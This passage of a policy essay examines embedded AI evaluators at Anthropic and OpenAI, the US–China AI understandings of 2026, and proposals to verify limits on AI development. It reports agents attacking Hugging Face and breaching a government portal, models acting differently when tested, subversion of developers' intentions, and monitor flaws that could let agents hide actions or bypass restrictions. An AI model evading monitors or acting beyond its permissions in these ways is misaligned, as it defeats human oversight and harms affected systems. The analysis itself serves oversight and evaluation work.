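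From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, tried out an embedded evaluation at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and their OpenAI laptops never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions.

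This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can be useful. OpenAI had strong reasons to want a working monitor that summer, yet two outside evaluators still found vulnerabilities in it within three weeks. OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards, and that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the systems in use. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They expected more openness in future.

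### The dispute over publication

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from later that week, describes the difficulty, which is that a company may regard as a trade secret the same information an evaluator needs to explain a risk. For instance, Anthropic counts information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive, but it is hard to support a claim that a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one without saying something about how Anthropic trained it.

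Companies have legitimate reasons to redact evaluators' reports. An evaluator who has worked at two rivals could unintentionally carry valuable ideas from one to the other, and a detailed description of a weak safeguard could help someone defeat it. But hidden redactions make a favourable report weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a clean result from an inspection that finds half of all violations lowered suspicion from 20 per cent to about 11. If the company could quietly remove half of the bad findings, suspicion would fall only to 0.15/0.95, or about 16 per cent. This also hurts honest companies, because readers cannot distinguish their clean reports from edited ones.

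Visible redactions do less damage than hidden ones, because a reader who knows that the company cut something from the section on monitoring can at least remain suspicious about monitoring.

On 14 October, METR set out its own conditions, proposing that AI developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

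### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious people or rivals. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does.

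Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

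METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
3. Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

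SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

The first tier is a weak safeguard because a company that must approve publication can withhold a bad result. It may still be a sensible way to try out a new partner. However, an announcement that names several evaluators together can make their rights look more alike than they are. Readers of a favourable SecureBio report should know that Anthropic had to approve its publication, and they can give METR's reports more weight.

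METR published an uncomfortable estimate of how much progress on Anthropic's models had sped up three weeks after the agreement and two weeks before the company's stock market listing. This is mildly reassuring about METR's freedom to publish. It is weaker evidence about findings that depend on confidential documents, which Anthropic would have more grounds to redact.

### OpenAI's four assessors

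On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own job, for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. At a conference that day, Altman said that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

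**Apollo Research**, which studies deception by AI models, will send six people for four months. They will look for signs that OpenAI's models work against their developers' intentions, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

**METR** will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, and look at records of what they did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

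**Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

**Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than the others, because an audit has to produce a conclusion for people outside the company.

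Apollo's terms are the most detailed that OpenAI or the evaluators have published, so they are the fairest comparison with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models subverting their developers' intentions |
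| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have them | Selected models, training data, test results, records of interventions and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for reasons of security, technical practicality or intellectual property |
| Publication | Without prior approval | Two reports, covering methods, conclusions and limitations |
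| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined confidential material | Confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| What it cannot remove | METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices | A finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about a redaction | METR can question it publicly | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

*OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, The Geek's Russian report on Apollo's announcement, is the source for the grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information.

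Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on publication are more similar than the criticism of OpenAI might suggest. Neither company can suppress a conclusion only because it dislikes it, and both evaluators can tell readers that something is missing. The companies differ more in what the evaluators can see and whom they can talk to.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he argues that it has not done what Altman promised. An employee can look around, whereas OpenAI's assessors receive the models, records and contacts that OpenAI considers relevant to their particular job. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cites its White House Accord commitments but not Altman's earlier pledge, which went much further. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI may be backing away from the pledge, but he hopes the pilot will lead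 to something broader.

Other researchers object to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

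The effect of the approved list depends on who is on it. If 1,000 employees did relevant work, five of them knew about a serious problem, and OpenAI approved 50 at random, there would be about a 23 per cent chance that the list included at least one of the five. OpenAI presumably picks people who know the system under review, which should improve the odds. But it could also, without meaning to hide anything, leave out a team whose problems nobody in charge has noticed. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots", but a company can't list the employees who know about them.

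Apollo also faces tighter limits on publishing what it learns in conversation. It can use such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell its readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a formal statement gives readers something to hold the company to. But the rule also lets OpenAI decline to confirm an accurate remark because it is embarrassing. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

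OpenAI answers that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models most important for judging the company's current safety claims.

The critics seem to be right if "employee-like" is given its plain meaning, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. Anthropic may have fallen short as well. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that neither company is giving the full access the phrase promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

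The narrower design does have one advantage. Apollo will assess four claims that OpenAI has put in writing:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

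These claims are about how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice. An evaluator could find any of them false. Michael Power saw that well-organised paperwork was enough to satisfy many audits, but it would be hard for OpenAI to satisfy Apollo that way. A team with a broad remit and full access, by contrast, can spend months exploring and end with a list of impressions. The best arrangement would probably combine written claims like these with the freedom to look elsewhere when something seems wrong.

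### The three dismissals

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI objected to how they had dealt with outside safety organisations.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

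Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups would now expect to be fired next.

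OpenAI gives a different account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said it had also found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in public, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They declined to give details, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

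In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further. Mowshowitz writes that most commenters outside OpenAI believed the researchers, while current employees stayed silent.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its investigation, which contains the evidence they would need. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a rule about documents while doing a job that consisted of sharing information, and a company tired of his criticism could choose to enforce the rule strictly. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for pulling back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six or seven weeks later, which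 is some evidence against the worst interpretation of the dismissals.

Whichever account is correct, other employees will judge their own risk of dismissal by what they believe about the three colleagues. An engineer who would tell an evaluator about a problem at a 1 per cent risk of dismissal may keep quiet at 5 per cent. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers said that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid. If so, evaluators will find it harder to learn where to look, even if OpenAI gives them every document they ask for.

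The approved list could help here, because employees on it have permission to talk to the evaluators, which should make it harder for OpenAI to punish them for it later. METR's proposal for private interviews would protect more people, because OpenAI would not learn who had said what. But OpenAI would then have to trust METR with its secrets, and METR's staff might one day work for a rival.

### Who picks the evaluators, and how many there are

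Both companies chose their own evaluators, as polluting factories in Gujarat did before a reform made their audits more honest. Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

That standard removes the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on AI companies for access. A company may invite somebody else after a harsh report, even if it never paid the evaluator. Evaluators also have a reason to be rigorous, because one that misses an obvious problem loses the credibility that made the company want it. METR's reputation is currently strong enough that a discussion on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* referred to its "monopoly on trust". That probably gives METR some bargaining power with the companies, but it also means that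 METR's mistakes could affect what the public believes about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Another worry is the number of evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access also have to deal with the large volume of documents an employee receives, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He would still rather have them than not, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

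In the pilot at OpenAI, two people found several vulnerabilities in three weeks, so small teams can find problems. It is much harder for them to show that no more exist, and finding several so quickly suggests that there were others.

Two independent teams examining the same system could estimate how many flaws neither has found. If one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists, then the second team found 40 per cent of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, the total would be about 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, but it is better than having no estimate.

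OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different jobs. This covers more ground, but it means their findings can't be compared, except perhaps those of Apollo and METR, which both look for misbehaviour in training.

### What the law adds

Neither arrangement obliges the company to act on a bad report. METR or Apollo can publish, and customers, employees and governments can respond. Under the White House Accord, a committee of the company's own board receives the auditors' findings. A company that invited its evaluators voluntarily can also stop inviting them.

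Existing law fills only part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Two other California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer could have used the certificate in its defence if sued over an injury. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person could lose a lawsuit because of a certifier's mistake.

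Amodei takes the opposite view of liability. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposed five principles for legislation on the most advanced models:

1. companies assess the risks of their models
2. outsiders test the models and audit the companies
3. evaluators work inside each company
4. a speed limit prevents AI systems from fully taking over the improvement of their successors
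5. the pace of development depends on progress in safety.

He wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the authorities could block its training or use. The voluntary arrangements lack these powers. With them, an evaluator could lose its licence as well as a client, and a finding could have consequences that the company did not choose. In the inspection game, publication alone may cause only a small loss L for a company with much to gain from a new model, but blocking the model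 would cause a large one.

The proposal is only an outline, and Mowshowitz doubts that testing and auditing rules would do much unless someone explains how to give them force. He thinks a company determined to game a required risk report probably could, and cites Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as a warning. Others think Amodei's whole approach is too mild. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answered the essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

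Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily, though not always as strictly as Amodei recommends for all companies. He suggests that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build later ones. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days. It has also postponed training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. An embedded evaluator could easily check both delays, because doing so only requires confirming when something happened.

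Courts can also force a company to answer questions, which an invited evaluator cannot do. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A plaintiff can demand documents under court order and use them without OpenAI's permission. But such a lawsuit usually comes after the damage is done, and a judge is a poor substitute for someone who understands how OpenAI trains its models.

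### What a favourable report can establish

The strength of a favourable report depends largely on how much the evaluator had to rely on the company's word. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers the extent of this reliance. The lowest level is a limited-access audit of particular systems over a limited period, which is close to what outside testers were already doing. At higher levels, auditors need more unpublished information and rely less on the company's word. The highest level requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, and is meant to be strong enough to support an international agreement.

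By that standard, Apollo's four months at OpenAI rank towards the lower end, because OpenAI selects the models and much of the evidence. METR's position at Anthropic is probably higher, since it has continuing access to internal systems, but neither arrangement comes near the top. An evaluator with a staff account can see only what is stored in the systems that account can open, and would have difficulty finding a training run that managers had deliberately kept elsewhere. That gap may be acceptable when a company has invited its evaluators in, but not between rivals who expect each other to cheat.

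Within its scope, a good evaluation can establish a lot about a company's practices. METR can check whether Anthropic ran a promised test, whether an incident in the logs also appears in the public report, and whether a safeguard covers all the internal uses the company says it does. Most of these questions have definite answers in the records, but the answers go out of date. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked.

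Conclusions about a model are much less secure, because nobody can test every situation it will encounter. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 3,000 times and sees no attempts to evade its monitors. The evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of attempts is below about one in 1,000 runs. If the company's staff run the model a million times, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 1,000 attempts. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about three million runs without an attempt.

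Even that assumes the test runs resemble ordinary use. Models may behave differently when they recognise they are being tested, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that this could distort its own results. This is one reason to let evaluators see records of how staff use a model day to day, as METR can at Anthropic and as Apollo's third claim requires at OpenAI. Such records are closer to the behaviour that matters, though they cover only situations that have already arisen. A favourable report on OpenAI's largest training run would likewise apply only to that run, and the next would need its own assessment.

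## The US–China understandings on AI of 2026

The understandings on AI that the United States and China reached in 2026 include no publicly known checks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few outsiders read some of their records. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The published wording on all three points is a few sentences long.

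### What each government announced

China confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Bessent discussed the dialogue with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents involving AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. US limits on advanced chip sales to China were not on the agenda for the AI talks.

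Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September each government published its own list of results. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists AI seventh of eight items. It announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, which has nearly the same sentences, so officials probably agreed on the wording together. The main difference is that the American list calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and claims that both leaders agreed to use this term. The Chinese list has no such item and uses "AI" throughout.

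Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Trump spoke that day of "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

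In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) attributes to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. He did not mention military decisions in that sentence, and he described what the countries should do, not what they had agreed. He had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). The Chinese account is therefore compatible with Bessent's but does little to confirm it.

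| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, November 2024 | White House statement on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official summary makes the same point |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" |
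| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview: humans always involved | Xi, through Xinhua: AI always under human control |

### From nuclear weapons to all military decisions

The 2024 statement came from a meeting in Lima between Xi and President Joe Biden, who had about two months left in office. The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step. It was unclear whether further talks would follow, and official talks on nuclear arms had already stalled.

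The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but the evidence for it is weaker, since both governments put the 2024 statement in writing. Its wording is also weaker, because it refers to human *involvement* rather than human *control*. The 2024 promise covered one rare decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and was probably easy to make, since neither president is likely to have wanted a computer to start a nuclear war. Human involvement in every military decision would be harder to accept, because armed forces want AI partly for its speed. It is also easier to fake. If an AI system proposes 600 targets an hour and ten officers must approve them, each officer has one minute per target, so a human is involved in every decision but has little control over it.

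Bessent also gave three versions of the rule in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that SI makes, then that SI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions, and finally that neither side should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. A general who ordered an attack but let a swarm of drones choose its own targets would satisfy the last version and break the first. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

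Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. The United States is moving in the same direction. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and that two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement in the American military have not passed.

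Vague wording may have made agreement possible. Both governments described their summit in May as a success for "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared their accounts and concluded that they did not mean the same thing by it. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity can help two presidents get through a summit, but it is little help to an officer who needs to know whether a particular weapon is allowed.

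### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most practical of the three understandings because it would give officials something to do. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone". But AI incidents mostly start inside companies, and a government can only pass on information it has.

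Paul Triolo, who advises businesses on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. July's attack on Hugging Face shows why. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July, but according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company did not work out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing for a week, even with a direct telephone line.

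The two sides also need a threshold for sending an alert. Triolo expects an alert when an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects alerts only for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. A low threshold might produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them closely, while a high one leaves out small break-ins that a suspicious government could mistake for preparations for an attack.

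Someone has to be on duty to judge an alert. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutes. A diplomat could pass on that an agent has escaped, but might not know whether it can copy itself or how to block it.

Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful alert would describe what the system did, which could reveal how capable it is or which unpatched software flaw it exploited. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms inspections. The trade-off may be especially awkward here because American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their outputs, an accusation Beijing rejects.

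Finally, both sides need to know what happens after an alert. The receiving government will want to ask questions, and the sender may have to shut a system down or share technical details that would help the other side defend itself. Without an agreed procedure, officials would have to negotiate these steps during the incident.

The governments appear to have published very little of this by the end of November 2026:

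| What the channel needs | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| Duties on companies to report at home | Nothing as part of the understanding |
| A threshold for alerts | Bessent has spoken of "national security" and "serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Named staff or offices | None |
| Protection for sensitive information | Nothing |
| A procedure after an alert | Nothing |

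Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. In *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, published on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the Brazilian outlet Veja expected the two sides to settle the details within days. They may have done so privately, and there are good reasons to keep some of the arrangements secret, but companies can't follow a reporting threshold they haven't been told about.

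### How much an alert can prove

A channel with all five parts would still carry only one government's word. Suppose that a cyberattack shuts down hospitals in Shanghai. Chinese officials see a 30 per cent chance that the US government did it on purpose, and a 70 per cent chance that an American company's agents did it by accident. Washington then sends a message saying it was an accident. Chinese officials think that Washington would send this message after 90 per cent of real accidents, but also after 50 per cent of deliberate attacks, as a lie. Their suspicion should then fall to

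(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9)

or about 19 per cent. That is a useful reduction in a crisis. But if they think Washington would lie after 90 per cent of attacks, the message tells them nothing and their suspicion stays at 30 per cent.

The absence of a message is also evidence. In the first case, it raises suspicion from 30 per cent to about 68 per cent (0.15/0.22). So when a channel usually works, a missed alert looks like a sign of guilt, even if a company has just not yet noticed what its agents are doing. Opening the channel before companies have a duty to report could therefore make some crises worse.

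An alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a real attacker would be giving up surprise. Governments also have a selfish reason to send honest alerts when the other side is likely to discover an accident and mistake it for an attack, since reporting it is then safer than waiting. The channel therefore depends less on goodwill than a promise to limit AI would. The incentive to report is weaker when the victim might never find out, or might blame ordinary criminals.

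The channel will have to overcome habits of blame. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA reports. An American official who shares Bessent's assumption will find it hard to believe an honest Chinese message about an accident.

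### Contact without evidence of compliance

Regular talks may be worth having even if they settle nothing. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim is to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks dialogue could build some confidence, but that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

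Neither government has shown much interest in going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry had already dismissed American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times.

None of this contact would show whether either side keeps its word about military decisions. Satellite images cannot show whether an officer approved a drone's target. A government could break the Shenzhen understanding for years without its rival finding out, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. It could also demonstrate its software honestly and then change it. Inspecting data centres would not help much either, because it would show how much computing a country does rather than who makes its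 military decisions.

The understanding may still have some effect. Officers and officials who already worry about automated weapons can cite it in arguments with their superiors, and each government can cite it to object if the other openly hands a major decision to a machine. Both effects would be stronger if the two sides had signed a text containing the sentence. The two militaries may produce a more formal document on a related subject. According to the Chinese list of September's results, they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

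### Reliance on Trump and Xi

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This statement relies on personal trust between the two leaders and offers no assurance for when one of them is no longer in charge. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described meetings between the two presidents as the anchor of the relationship, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid supplement from Chinese state media in the Los Angeles Times.

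Personal diplomacy may also have helped Reagan and Gorbachev reach the INF Treaty, but that treaty set up inspections that continued after both men had left office. Trump and Xi have so far produced an unwritten understanding and a channel whose details are unknown.

Chinese experts seem aware of the weakness. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, said personal diplomacy matters but saw the military talks and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Wu Xinbo, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice.

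Those teams are working in difficult conditions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington's politics as threats to the détente. The November exchange on AI was due around the Shenzhen summit, but neither government seems to have published an account of it by the end of the month.

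Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. At the summit, they could improve the channel without exposing any secrets by naming an office in each capital and defining what counts as an incident. Officials could then use the channel under later presidents who had never met.

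## Proposals to verify a US–China limit on AI development

The agreements Presidents Trump and Xi reached in 2026 do not limit how powerful an AI system either country may build, but researchers have worked out in some detail how the two governments could check such a limit. Their designs rely on declarations, inspectors and a numerical rule, which makes them more like the INF Treaty than the Shenzhen understanding. Some of the technology still needs years of work, and a recent economic model suggests that even good monitoring might support a pause for less than two years.

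### Why most proposals start with chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build a leading AI model. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and send without leaving much trace. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that a factory has to make and a data centre has to house, power and cool. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that this makes compute the easiest of the three to control verifiably. They expect controlling compute to stay useful even if methods change, because every AI system has to run on hardware.

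They also estimated which agreements two states could verify now, and which after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming, for example, that algorithms will improve quickly and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
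| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on training is a rule about what data centres compute, so by this estimate nobody could fully verify it today. The five years would start only once governments fund the work. The pessimistic estimate for weapons suggests that the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would be hard to verify.

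### A limit on large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a complete draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. A milder agreement could use the treaty's checks with looser limits.

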